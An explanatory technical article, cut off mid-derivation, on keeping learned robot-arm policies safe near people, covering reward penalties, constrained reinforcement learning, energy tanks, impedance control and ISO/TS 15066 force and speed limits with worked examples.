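# Hard energy limits and learned penalties for keeping robot policies safe

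## Where a limit on a robot's effort can be placed

Some robots work within reach of people, without a fence, and sooner or later they touch someone. Engineers keep such contact harmless by limiting the robot's effort, which can mean how hard it pushes, how fast it moves or how much energy its motors put into the motion. If a programmer has written out every movement in advance, an engineer can check the program. But a growing number of robots run a policy, a learned program that turns what the robot senses into commands, and engineers can't tell what a policy will command next by reading it. That leaves two ways to limit effort. Training can penalize it, so that the policy learns to use little, or the controller can cap it at a set amount, whatever the policy commands.

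Suppose a learned policy controls an arm with 18 kg of moving parts, which carries a 3 kg metal part to a worker's bench and sets it down. The bench is usually clear, but sometimes the worker's hand is in the way. The arm resembles a common research machine, the Franka Research 3, which weighs about 18.3 kg and has a rated payload of 3 kg, a reach of 855 mm and a top speed of 2 m/s at the tool (Franka Robotics, *Datasheet Franka Research 3*, 2026). A good safety record for the arm does not guarantee that the worker is safe, because the edges of the metal part and the bench behind the hand also affect the risk. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, an international safety standard for industrial robots, treats only an application as collaborative, never the robot by itself (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026).

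### Force, energy and power

Force is a push or pull, measured in newtons (N). The 3 kg part weighs about 29 N. Torque is the turning effort at a joint, equal to the force times its distance from the joint's axis. Holding the part 0.8 m out from the shoulder takes about 24 newton-metres (N·m) at that joint, not counting the arm's own weight. The Franka's four larger joints can each produce up to 87 N·m, so one of them could press sideways with roughly 100 N at full reach, or nearly 300 N on something 30 cm from its axis.

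Work, measured in joules (J), is force times the distance moved in the direction of the force. Lifting the part by 10 cm takes about 3 J. An arm that presses on something immovable does no work, however hard it presses, so a limit on work does not limit that force.

A moving body's kinetic energy is half its mass times its speed squared. For a blow to the hand, the mass to use is the effective mass, which is what the person struck would feel at that point and in that direction. It is less than the full 21 kg because the links near the base hardly move when the tool does. Zanella and colleagues' review gives the standard's rule of thumb, half the moving mass plus the load, which comes to 12 kg here. The arm then carries 1.5 J at 0.5 m/s, 6 J at 1 m/s, and 24 J at its top speed of 2 m/s.

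Power is the rate at which energy flows, in watts (W), or joules per second. For a single joint it is torque times joint speed:

P = τ × ω

with τ in newton-metres and ω in radians per second. A shoulder joint turning at 1.5 rad/s with 20 N·m behind it delivers 30 W. If none of that went into friction or lifting, a fifth of a second would supply the 6 J that the arm carries at 1 m/s. Adding up the products for all the joints gives the total flow from the motors into the arm, and the sum turns negative when the motors are braking. This is the sum that Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, use to keep account of what a learned policy spends. It needs only the commanded torques and the measured joint motion, which makes it cheap to compute on a running robot.

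### What training rewards

A policy is usually a neural network. At each step it takes in the state (joint angles and speeds, perhaps camera images or a force reading) and puts out an action, such as a new target position for the tool. In reinforcement learning nobody shows it the right action. A training program runs the policy over and over, mostly in simulation, and scores every step with a number, the reward. On the bench task the reward might rise as the part nears its place, with a bonus for setting it down. The program then adjusts the network so as to raise the expected total:

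J = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. The E stands for expectation, an average over all the ways a run can go, so a policy with a high expected reward can still do badly in some runs.

Other policies learn by copying human demonstrations, which is called behaviour cloning. Plain behaviour cloning has no reward from which a designer could subtract a penalty for effort. The limits further down the chain work the same way for both kinds of policy.

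### From command to torque

A policy rarely drives the motors directly. In the bench example it issues a command 50 to 100 times a second, and a low-level controller turns the latest command into joint torques about 1,000 times a second. Many policies issue commands less often. In *USER* (2026), a system for training policies on real robots, the policy sends targets to a Franka arm 10 times a second. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) describes a controller for vision-language-action models, which are large networks that work from camera images and written instructions. The policy updates 15 times a second, and the controller interpolates a smooth path between updates at 1,000 points a second.

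At 1 m/s, the tool travels 10 cm between the commands of a 10 Hz policy, 2 cm between those of a 50 Hz policy and 1 mm between controller cycles. A slow policy may detect the hand but have no chance to respond before contact. A check inside the controller can cut the torque within about a millimetre of travel, but the arm will keep moving with the kinetic energy it already has.

Much of this work relies on one type of controller, the impedance controller. The idea goes back to 1985, when Hogan, in *Impedance Control*, argued that a robot handling objects cannot get by with controlling position alone or force alone, and that its dynamic behaviour, the way it gives when something pushes on it, needs control as well. An impedance controller makes the tool behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to a target:

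F = K(x_target − x) + D(v_target − v)

K is the stiffness in newtons per metre, D the damping, x the tool's position and v its speed. The controller calculates the force F and uses the arm's geometry to convert it into joint torques. *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (van den Brandt, van Beek and Torta, 2026) compares the effect to a rubber band that pulls harder the further the tool is from its target. If an object blocks the way, the tool pushes on the object.

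Suppose a hand on the bench blocks the arm, and the policy has placed its target 10 cm beyond the hand. With a stiffness of 200 N/m, which van den Brandt and colleagues chose to avoid excessive contact forces, the arm pushes with a steady 20 N. At the Franka's maximum stiffness of 3,000 N/m, the same target would produce a push of 300 N, if the joints could supply it. The stretched spring also stores energy equal to half the stiffness times the stretch squared, which is 1 J in the first case and 15 J in the second. If the hand slips free, that energy speeds up the arm. *A Survey of Robot Manipulation in Contact* (2021) identifies this stored energy as a source of instability, especially when a learning method is involved.

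A low spring stiffness K does not limit the force F, because the policy can move the target further away when a person holds the tool back. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) argues for this reason that the stiffness a person feels comes mostly from the policy's learned reactions, and that a policy can make an arm with soft springs stiff or an arm with stiff springs yielding.

The safety-rated functions run alongside the policy and the controller, monitoring a few quantities and stopping the robot when one of them crosses its limit. "Safety-rated" means that the manufacturer has built the function to a stated probability of dangerous failure. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* gives a probability below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for each function, or less than one dangerous failure in about 5.5 million hours. It also specifies that the robot stops, with its drive power removed,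 if a limit is crossed or an internal fault occurs. Neural networks have no such failure figure, and control code that a laboratory has written for an ordinary computer usually doesn't either.

The quantities these functions monitor differ from arm to arm, so a buyer should check them. Power and force limiting is a mode of shared work that allows contact as long as force and pressure stay under set values. According to DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, a robot usually needs safe monitoring of torque or force, speed and position for this mode. Franka Robotics lists safety-rated limits on position, speed and distance for the Research 3, with certification still under way, but none on force, even though every joint has a torque sensor. A builder who wanted to rely on a force limit with that arm would have to show by other means that it holds.

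### Where the limit can go, and what it promises

A designer can put the limit into the training objective. The simplest form is a reward penalty, a charge for effort at every step:

reward = task reward − λ × (sum of |τ × ω| over the joints)

The designer picks λ, the weight on the energy penalty in the reward. The penalty usually leads the policy to use less energy, but the policy can still use a great deal when the task reward is large enough. For example, if pushing past an obstacle takes a few joules and earns a large bonus, pushing increases the total reward.

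The other form used in training is a learned constraint. The designer defines a cost and sets a budget d for its total over one run, and training searches for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected cost stays within d. *ECO* (2026) treats the energy use of a walking humanoid in this way. The designer no longer has to guess a λ and can state the budget in physical units. However, the constraint limits only the average cost, and *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a simple example of how little protection that may provide. The budget is 25, and a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget. On the bench, those ten runs could well be the ones in which someone's hand is in the way.

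*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can stay within its budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers a robot that has just reached a narrow passage near people. An average taken from the moment of deployment does not bound the risk from that point on, because low risk earlier can offset high risk in the passage. Tetteh and Fleming note that the usual training method, which raises the penalty weight whenever the measured average is over budget, does not guarantee that even the average stays within budget once neural networks are involved.

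For this reason, *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) puts penalties and limits on expected cost together in the weakest of three levels of safety, where a method only encourages the robot to respect a constraint. At the middle level the constraint holds with a stated probability, and at the top level it holds at every step. The grouping is fair when judged by the safety of the worker's hand, but the two methods differ for whoever designs the training, because only a limit on expected cost sets a target that can be checked.

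An enforced limit sits further down and applies to every command while the robot runs. Inside the control loop, it can be a cap on power or an energy tank, which is a running account of the energy the motors may still put into the arm. The tank was originally meant to ensure passivity, the property that a system never gives out more energy than it has stored or been given. Zanella, Palli and colleagues place the tank between the policy and the motors, where it works with any policy as long as the commanded torques are accessible. That condition rules out an arm that accepts position commands and does not expose its torques. The remaining place for a limit is in the safety-rated functions, which stop the robot when it exceeds a set speed or force.

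An enforced limit guarantees a bound under stated assumptions, such as that the motors deliver the commanded torque, the sensors read accurately and the code runs on time. Brunke and colleagues make the general point that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions built into the problem. A safety-rated function also rests on assumptions, but its manufacturer has quantified how often the hardware will violate them.

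Designers can limit a robot's effort both during training and at run time. In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) use energy constraints in training and a filter on the policy's output at run time. They combine the two because training alone provides no guarantee, and a filter alone can disrupt a policy that has not learned to limit its energy use. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) similarly recommends soft shaping during training and a hard filter while the robot runs.

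### Two questions to ask of any limit

One difference is whether the limit still holds in an unfamiliar situation, meaning a state, object, surface or disturbance that training did not cover. If the worker puts on a thick glove of a kind that never appeared in training, the tendency and the average give no assurance, because both describe behaviour only in the situations that training sampled. A cap on motor power does not depend on the glove, so it still holds. But the assumptions behind a power cap or a speed limit can fail in other ways. If someone loads a 5 kg part, the effective mass rises from 12 to 14 kg, and a speed limit of 1 m/s that was meant to allow 6 J now allows 7 J.

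It also matters whether the limit applies to the quantity that causes harm. Suppose the robot's arm traps a person's hand against the edge of the bench and keeps pressing with 100 N. Nothing moves, so speed and power are zero and the tank loses no energy. Limits on speed, power and tank energy are all satisfied for as long as the hand is stuck. Only a limit on force would detect the problem, and to set one, the designer has to know how much force a hand can take.

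## Working out how much force and energy a person can take

The usual source for that figure is ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It gives force and pressure limits for each part of the body, meant to mark the point at which contact begins to hurt. The force limit for a trapped hand is 140 N, so a steady 100 N would be within it but might still exceed the pressure limit. For a short blow that leaves the hand free to recoil, which ISO calls transient contact, the force limit doubles to 280 N.

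### Where the figures come from

Part of the table comes from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a small metal probe against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body, slowly raising the force until the pressure began to hurt. Accounts differ on how much of the table rests on this work. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* credits the study with limits on both force and pressure. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues attribute only the pressure limits to it. They describe the force limits for blunt contact as estimates from the literature, which ISO included as preliminary values. Their account is more detailed, and they repeated the Mainz procedure themselves. If they are right, the force limits, which designers need to calculate a safe speed, have weaker support than the pressure limits.

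ISO reviewed the specification in 2022 and still lists it as current (ISO, 2016). In February 2025, it included most of the specification's requirements in the new edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications (ISO, 2025). The contact limits are in Annex M, which is "informative", meaning that it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Anyone preparing a workplace for approval should take the values from that annex rather than from the many papers that reprint the 2016 table.

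ISO (2025) covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and that admit only working adults. It excludes consumer products, healthcare robots, service robots that the public can reach, and the hazards of mounting an arm on a mobile platform. The worker's bench is therefore in scope, but the same arm in a shop, a care home or a kitchen is not. A builder could still use the method in those places, and ISO's 2016 text suggests that its principles may be useful outside industry. The numbers are harder to reuse because they are for healthy adults, not children or frail people.

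### From a force to a speed

A controller can't measure the force of a collision before it happens, so the specification uses a simple collision model to convert each force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues examine the model step by step in their 2026 review.

The model treats the robot as a mass m_R, its effective mass, moving at speed v towards a body part of mass m_H that is at rest. A spring of stiffness k between them stands for the soft tissue. When they touch, the spring shortens, which slows the robot and speeds up the body part until both move at the same speed, v*. At that instant the spring is at its shortest and the force is at its highest. Momentum stays the same throughout, which gives the shared speed:

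m_R v = (m_R + m_H) v*

The two masses now have less kinetic energy between them than the robot had before the contact. The difference has gone into the spring:

½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) v*² = ½ μ v², where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

The quantity μ is the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force F holds an energy of

E = F² / (2k)

Setting the two energies equal, with F at its limit, gives the highest speed at which the robot may arrive:

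v = F / √(μk)

The remaining values can be looked up. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's forces, stiffnesses and masses for 12 body regions. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) gives the same force and stiffness for the hand. For the arm at the bench, m_R is 12 kg, as found earlier from the specification's rule of thumb, m_R = M/2 + m_L, where M is the moving mass and m_L is the load.

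Suppose the robot strikes a free hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. At 280 N, the tissue stores 280² / (2 × 75,000), or about 0.52 J. With a reduced mass of 0.57 kg for the robot and hand, that energy gives a speed limit of about 1.35 m/s.

Now suppose the arm strikes the worker's back instead. The force limit for a short blow is 420 N, the stiffness is 35 N/mm and the effective mass is 40 kg. The tissue can absorb about 2.5 J, nearly five times as much as the hand. But the reduced mass is 9.2 kg, so the speed limit is about 0.74 m/s, roughly half the limit for the hand.

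The arm's speed limit is lower for the back than for a free hand because the back moves less when hit. At 1.35 m/s the arm carries 11 J, but it knocks the light hand aside and only 5% of that energy goes into the tissue. At 0.74 m/s it carries 3.3 J, and 77% of that goes into the back. A designer who caps energy in the controller therefore has to specify whether the cap applies to the arm's energy or to the energy that goes into the tissue. For the free hand, the limit is 11 J for the arm and 0.52 J for the tissue.

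The same calculation for other parts of the body gives a wide range of speeds. The forces in this table are the limits for a short blow. They are double the limits for a trapped body part, except on the face, where Zanella and colleagues apply no increase.

| Body region | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Energy in the tissue (J) | Speed limit for a 12 kg arm (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
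| Hands and fingers | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 1.35 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 320 | 40 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.22 |
| Back and shoulders | 420 | 35 | 40 | 2.5 | 0.74 |
| Chest | 280 | 25 | 40 | 1.6 | 0.58 |
| Lower legs | 260 | 60 | 75 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The chest and the hand have the same force limit, but the arm must approach the chest at less than half the speed allowed for the hand, even though the chest is three times softer. In *From Head to Toe*, Behrens and Elkmann (2019) read the specification as forbidding any impact to the head or neck, so the 0.13 m/s figure for the face is better treated as a warning than as permission. The face still matters at the bench because a worker may lean in to look at the part. Zanella and colleagues point out that a robot that can't tell which body part is in its path has to keep to the limit for the most sensitive one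 it could reach.

The speed in the formula is relative, so if the worker's hand is moving towards the arm at 0.5 m/s, the arm may move at only 0.85 m/s. The arm must already be within the limit before contact. In this model the force on the free hand peaks about 4 milliseconds after the first touch, and the force on the back after about 25. A policy that issues 50 commands a second has 20 milliseconds between commands, so the force on the hand will usually have peaked before the next command.

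### Which way the assumptions err

ISO/TS 15066 derives its speed limit by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part move on together. Zanella and colleagues derive the same limit without this assumption. Real collisions lie somewhere between fully inelastic and a perfect bounce, but the force peaks before any rebound begins, so the rebound can't change the peak.

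The model also leaves out the motors. It assumes that momentum stays constant, which is true only if nothing else pushes on the two masses, but a policy may well keep driving the motors during the impact. If the motors exert a steady 100 N at the tool, the peak force on the back rises from 420 N to about 500 N, well over the limit. The peak on the free hand rises by only about 5 N. The model therefore underestimates the danger, especially for heavy body parts.

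The mass of the body part is a bigger uncertainty. The specification assigns each region one value, which already includes some of the body's mass behind the point of contact. In an example from Zanella and colleagues, the forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the table lists 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder recoils with it. For the legs, the table lists the full body mass of 75 kg, since a standing person can't pull a leg away. But the right value also depends on posture, which the table doesn't account for.

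A hand behaves like 0.6 kg only when the wrist is loose. If the worker is gripping a fixture or leaning on the bench, more of the arm has to move with the hand. At 2 kg, the table's value for a forearm, the speed limit for the hand falls from 1.35 to 0.78 m/s. When a robot comes down on a hand resting on a table, Svarny and colleagues treat the hand's mass as infinite, because the table stops it from recoiling. For a Universal Robots UR10e with an effective mass of about 15 kg, the same 280 N then allows only 0.26 m/s. The robot arm at the bench also lowers its load towards a surface, so the free-hand speed would be the wrong limit for that part of the motion.

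#### The robot's own mass

The rule of thumb gives one number for every pose, but the true effective mass changes with the way the arm is folded and the direction of the blow. An arm that is about to strike in a direction in which its joints move easily feels light, and one that strikes along a nearly straight arm feels heavy. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi set out the exact expression:

1/m_R = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

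Here u is a unit vector in the direction of the blow. M is the inertia matrix, which describes how strongly the joints resist acceleration in the current pose (it is not the total mass M of the earlier rule). J is the Jacobian, the matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the point of contact. A modern arm's controller usually has both matrices, but it also needs the direction of the coming contact, and its model must include the load the arm is carrying.

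Zanella and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated Franka Panda, an arm much like the one at the bench, with an empty gripper. They placed the tool at points 5 cm apart throughout the workspace and computed the effective mass in 20 directions at each point. The simple rule gives 5.5 kg everywhere. Under that rule, the average permitted speed was 57% of the pose-dependent value for contact with the back and 90% for contact with the hand. The rule is therefore usually cautious and reduces productivity somewhat. However, it permits too much speed in poses where the true effective mass is above 5.5 kg, which the averages don't show.

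The gap between 57% and 90% follows from the reduced mass, which depends little on the heavier body's mass when the other body is very light. Halving the effective mass of the arm at the bench, from 12 to 6 kg, would raise the speed limit for the back by a third but the limit for the free hand by only about 2%. A lighter arm is therefore a good way to protect someone's torso, but does little to protect a free hand.

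Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a third approach, using an impedance controller to make the arm behave as if it were lighter. In their simulations, this allowed higher speeds under the specification's formula. It is less clear whether a real arm could do this during a blow to the hand, because a controller running at 1,000 cycles a second gets about four cycles before the force peaks, and the motors and gears also need time to respond. A builder who wants to claim a reduced mass should measure it in an impact.

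### What the volunteers felt

Between 2015 and 2019, Fraunhofer IFF, an applied research institute in Magdeburg, carried out studies meant to replace the preliminary force limits. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe the equipment. To test slow pressing, an operator turned a hand crank that pushed a rod against the volunteer, who used a handheld switch to release the force at the first slight pain. To test blows, the team swung a 6.5 or 16.5 kg pendulum at the volunteer, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they couldn't anticipate the pendulum and tense their muscles.

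Altogether, 112 people took part in the tests, which covered 28 places on the body. The doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there could disturb nerves that control vital functions. Behrens and colleagues used the results to propose new limits. For a short blow with a blunt object, they proposed 250 N on the back of the hand, close to the specification's 280 N. They proposed 180 N on the lower back and 100 N on the shoulder joint, while the specification allows 420 N on both.

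That difference comes mainly from the starting value for the back and shoulders, before any doubling for short blows. The specification sets it at 210 N, while the volunteer results were 110 N for the lower back and 60 N for the shoulder joint. The doubling itself contributes little. Behrens and colleagues found that people tolerated on average 1.8 times as much force in a blunt blow as in slow pressing, slightly less than the specification's factor of two, with a range from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body.

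#### One spring or two

The volunteers' data can also be used to check the specification's spring stiffness values, which nobody had tested by experiment because they came from the same literature survey as the force limits. In *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) plotted force against how far the tissue compressed and found that tissue stiffens as it compresses. The back of the hand has a stiffness of about 28 N/mm for the first 2.5 mm and about 48 N/mm after that, both well below the specification's 75 N/mm.

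A softer spring absorbs more energy before it reaches a given force. Based on the two measured slopes, the back of the hand absorbs about 0.69 J by the 250 N limit. The specification's single spring absorbs only 0.52 J, even though it goes up to 280 N. The single spring is therefore more cautious for the hand, and using the two-slope figure instead would raise the speed limit for a 12 kg arm from 1.35 to about 1.55 m/s.

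For the lower back, by contrast, the measurements give a lower limit than the specification. Behrens and Zimmermann measured a stiffness of about 38 N/mm over most of the range, close to the specification's 35 N/mm. But their force limit, 200 N in this version of the analysis, is less than half the specification's 420 N, and energy depends on the square of the force. The tissue's share of the energy falls from 2.5 J to about 0.63 J, and the speed limit from 0.74 to about 0.37 m/s. On these figures, the back can take no more energy than the hand, and the arm would have to approach it at a quarter of the speed allowed for the hand.

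Those results also have weaknesses. Behrens and Zimmermann had to scale up data from a small metal probe to estimate blunt contact, because their blunt probe was made of foam, which compressed and spoiled the measurement. The volunteers were strapped in place, unlike people standing at a bench. Pain thresholds also vary over short distances, so a value for one vertebra may not hold for the whole back. Even so, the results come from measurements on people, unlike the specification's force limits for blunt contact. Until the two agree, the cautious course is to meet the standard and also stay under the Fraunhofer value wherever it is lower.

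The Mainz pressure limits are also open to some doubt. Behrens and colleagues repeated the test on eleven people with an identical probe and found that the Mainz values were on average nearly three times as high as their own. For the abdomen, the Mainz group reported a force of 36 N, but the peak pressure they reported should correspond to about 335 N. A third group tested 90 men and got results much closer to those of Behrens and colleagues.

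### Pain and injury

Behrens and colleagues set each pain-onset limit at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, to match the percentile behind the specification's pressure limits. Three in four people have a threshold below that point, so most people feel some pain at the limit. On the back of the hand, for example, volunteers reported pain at 209 N on average, while the proposed limit is 250 N.

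Their fitted distribution implies that, at the specification's own limits, about four in five people would feel pain from a 280 N blow to the back of the hand, and about 98 in 100 from a 420 N blow to the lower back. The second figure is less certain because there are few data that far out on the curve, but both indicate that a robot can comply with the limits and still hurt people.

None of the tests at Magdeburg caused even a slight injury, and Behrens and colleagues estimate that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force at which pain begins. They suggest that pain may be too strict a standard, since it makes robots slow, and they call for a discussion about allowing slightly more. Their argument is somewhat persuasive for the hand, where bruising would start at around 600 N (three times the average pain threshold), more than twice what the specification permits.

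The factor of three between the force that causes pain and the force that causes bruising is a poor argument for relaxing the limits on the back. The average volunteer felt pain at 149 N on the lower back and 87 N on the shoulder joint. If bruising there also started at three times those forces, the specification's 420 N would be close to the start of bruising on the lower back and well past it on the shoulder. The factor also rests on little evidence. The pilot study that Behrens and Elkmann describe had groups of 14, 4 and 3 people and tested only the upper arm, the forearm and the back of the hand.

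Some earlier work on robot safety used the energy at which tissue breaks instead of pain. One advantage is that the energy needed to fracture a skull varies less between tests than the peak force does. But Zanella and colleagues note that such data come mostly from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, so they provide little information about bruises. Energy is also an incomplete measure of harm, since the same number of joules can be painful from a needle and barely noticeable from a foam ball. In the pilot study, power density, the energy delivered per unit of area and time, was the only measure whose injury threshold did not depend on the object's shape.

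## Training the policy to use less energy

Once a designer has a figure for how much a person's hand or back can withstand, they can train a policy to stay below it. The simplest method is a reward penalty, which adds one line to the training program, but the designer has to decide which quantity to penalize, and that decision affects what the policy learns.

### What each penalty charges for

Most penalties use the torque τ and the speed ω of each joint. A squared-torque penalty adds up τ² over the joints. It takes little compute, and *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it follows the heat lost in the motor windings, but it leaves out friction and mechanical work. A signed-power penalty adds up τ × ω and counts braking as negative. An absolute-power penalty adds up |τ × ω|, so braking increases the penalty.

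The table gives the penalty at one instant for the arm at the bench. In the first column, the shoulder applies 80 N·m, so the arm presses on a trapped hand with 100 N at a reach of 0.8 m. In the next two, the shoulder drives or brakes the arm with 20 N·m at 1.5 rad/s, which is 30 W. In the last, one joint drives at 30 W while another brakes at 30 W.

| Penalty | Pressing on a trapped hand | Driving | Braking | One joint driving, one braking |
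|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared torque, (N·m)² | 6,400 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Signed power, W | 0 | 30 | −30 | 0 |
| Absolute value of the summed power, W | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Sum of the absolute powers, W | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Positive power only, W | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Only the squared-torque term penalizes pressing on a trapped hand. It also penalizes holding the 3 kg part at full reach, but at 24 N·m that penalty is 576, less than a tenth of the penalty for pressing. A designer worried about trapping therefore has a reason to include the term, even alongside a power penalty.

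A robot can use less power without applying less force. *PhySA* (2026) found that a humanoid used 43% less power when walking with a correction module than without it. Its joint speeds were 35% lower, but torque was 6% higher. Total work fell by only 13% because the slower robot took 57% longer.

#### Why designers take the absolute value

A signed-power penalty rewards the policy for braking, because power is negative when the motors absorb energy. On a real robot this does little harm, because the motors can only absorb energy that something else has put into the motion. But a simulator's errors can add energy. Suppose a simulated foot sinks slightly into the floor, and the simulator pushes it out with 1 J more than the leg put in. A policy that brakes the rebound is rewarded for absorbing that extra joule, and it can do this again at every step. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains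 using Egocentric Vision* (Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) penalizes the absolute value of power to stop the policy from exploiting inaccurate contact simulation.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, give as a second reason that braking does not recharge the motor. They take the absolute value of each joint's power separately. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, instead took the absolute value of the joints' total power. That also prevents a negative penalty, but it lets one joint's braking cancel another joint's driving, as in the last column of the table.

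Penalizing the absolute value of power has a drawback near people, because it discourages braking as much as speeding up. Bringing the arm from rest to 1 m/s takes 6 J, and stopping it before it reaches the hand adds another 6 J to the penalized total. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) penalizes only positive power for a similar reason, since walking robots need to absorb energy to stay stable. Positive power also can't go below zero, so the policy can't earn reward from it. Penalizing only positive power looks like the better choice for an arm that should stop readily.

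None of these penalties measures what reaches the person. *Energy-Regularized Imitation Learning for Force- and Work-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2026) measures the absolute work at the joints, which it describes as a stand-in for the arm's effort, not the net work done on the object. The paper also notes that when a policy learns from demonstrations, the designer can't simply add the energy to the training error. The simulator calculates the torques only after the action has run, and training can't trace the energy back through the simulator to the network's weights.

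### Penalties on walking robots

Much of the experience with energy penalties comes from four-legged robots, where the aim was mostly efficiency and a natural gait. Tan and colleagues rewarded a small robot called Minitaur for the distance it ran, minus 0.008 times the energy it used. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, penalized signed power with a weight of 0.04. Their robot learned to walk at 0.375 m/s, trot at 0.9 m/s and bounce at 1.5 m/s without being programmed with those gaits. In simulation, its walk used about a third as much energy per metre as a conventional controller's. Agarwal and colleagues added penalties for dragging the feet and for knocking the legs against stairs, but these were to protect the robot.

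*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues, 2023) mentions both safety and saving energy as reasons to keep power low. Its penalty covers heat in the motor windings and friction in the joints, so it would penalize a motor that presses without moving. The experiments measured power and walking, but not the force of contact with a person.

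Aractingi and colleagues' results show how the penalty's weight trades energy against the task. With no penalty, the simulated robot lost 17.7 W at a commanded speed of 1.5 m/s and had a speed error of 0.08 m/s. A weight of 3 cut the loss to 11.0 W and raised the error to 0.14 m/s. A weight of 10 cut the loss to 7.7 W and raised the error to 0.20 m/s. They report that training no longer produced good policies at higher weights. A designer would have had to train the policy and measure it to learn that a weight of 3 gives 11.0 W.

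A large penalty can also make a robot learn to stand still, since standing still incurs very little penalty. Aractingi and colleagues prevented this by starting the penalties at zero and raising them gradually, so that the robot first learned to follow its speed command. Liang and colleagues saw the same failure when they set their energy weight to 1.5, as the robot stopped moving whenever they commanded more than 1.9 m/s. They also found that a fixed weight on power usually works only over a narrow range of speeds, so they divided the energy by the robot's own speed.

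### A penalty is a price

Suppose the worker's hand is in the way at the bench. The policy can wait for the hand to move, or it can push past and finish sooner, which earns 10 extra points. The energy penalty is 0.1 points per joule, and pushing past uses 20 J more than waiting, which adds 2 points to the penalty. Pushing past therefore scores 8 points more than waiting, so training favours it.

With a penalty just above 0.5 points per joule, that shove would lower the total reward, but a 5 J shove would still raise it. The soft tissue of a free hand reaches the ISO force limit at about 0.52 J. To discourage a shove that uses only 0.52 J of motor energy, the penalty would have to be more than 19 points per joule. Because the penalty applies equally to energy that lifts the part and energy that goes into the hand, lifting the 3 kg part by 10 cm would then lose about 58 points. Unless setting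 the part down earned more than that, the best policy would be to leave it where it was.

A designer can target harm more directly by penalizing contact force. The reward in *ECO*, for example, includes a penalty for forces on the robot's feet above 50 N. But a large enough bonus will outweigh this penalty too.

Some penalties even get cheaper as power rises. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) gives the policy a bonus for low power:

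bonus = w × exp(−P / μ)

Here P is the total absolute power of the arm or the legs, w is the size of the bonus, and μ is half the nominal peak power. Going from rest to half of peak power loses 63% of the bonus. Going from half to full power loses only another 23%, so each extra watt reduces the bonus less when the robot is already using a lot of power. The penalty can never exceed w, so a task reward larger than w outweighs it even at full power. Liang and colleagues use a similar exponential because unbounded penalties had made training unstable. The exponential is a sensible choice for a stable gait but a poor one for discouraging a rare, violent movement.

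### Letting training set the price

The usual framework for a learned constraint is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the reward. The constrained version adds the cost and its budget d:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R is its expected reward and J_C its expected cost. The cost could be the energy the motors use, in joules. To train a network on this problem, designers usually combine the two parts into a single expression called the Lagrangian:

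L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ does the same job as the weight in a reward penalty, but now the training program adjusts it. The program alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ itself:

λ ← max(0, λ + β (J_C − d))

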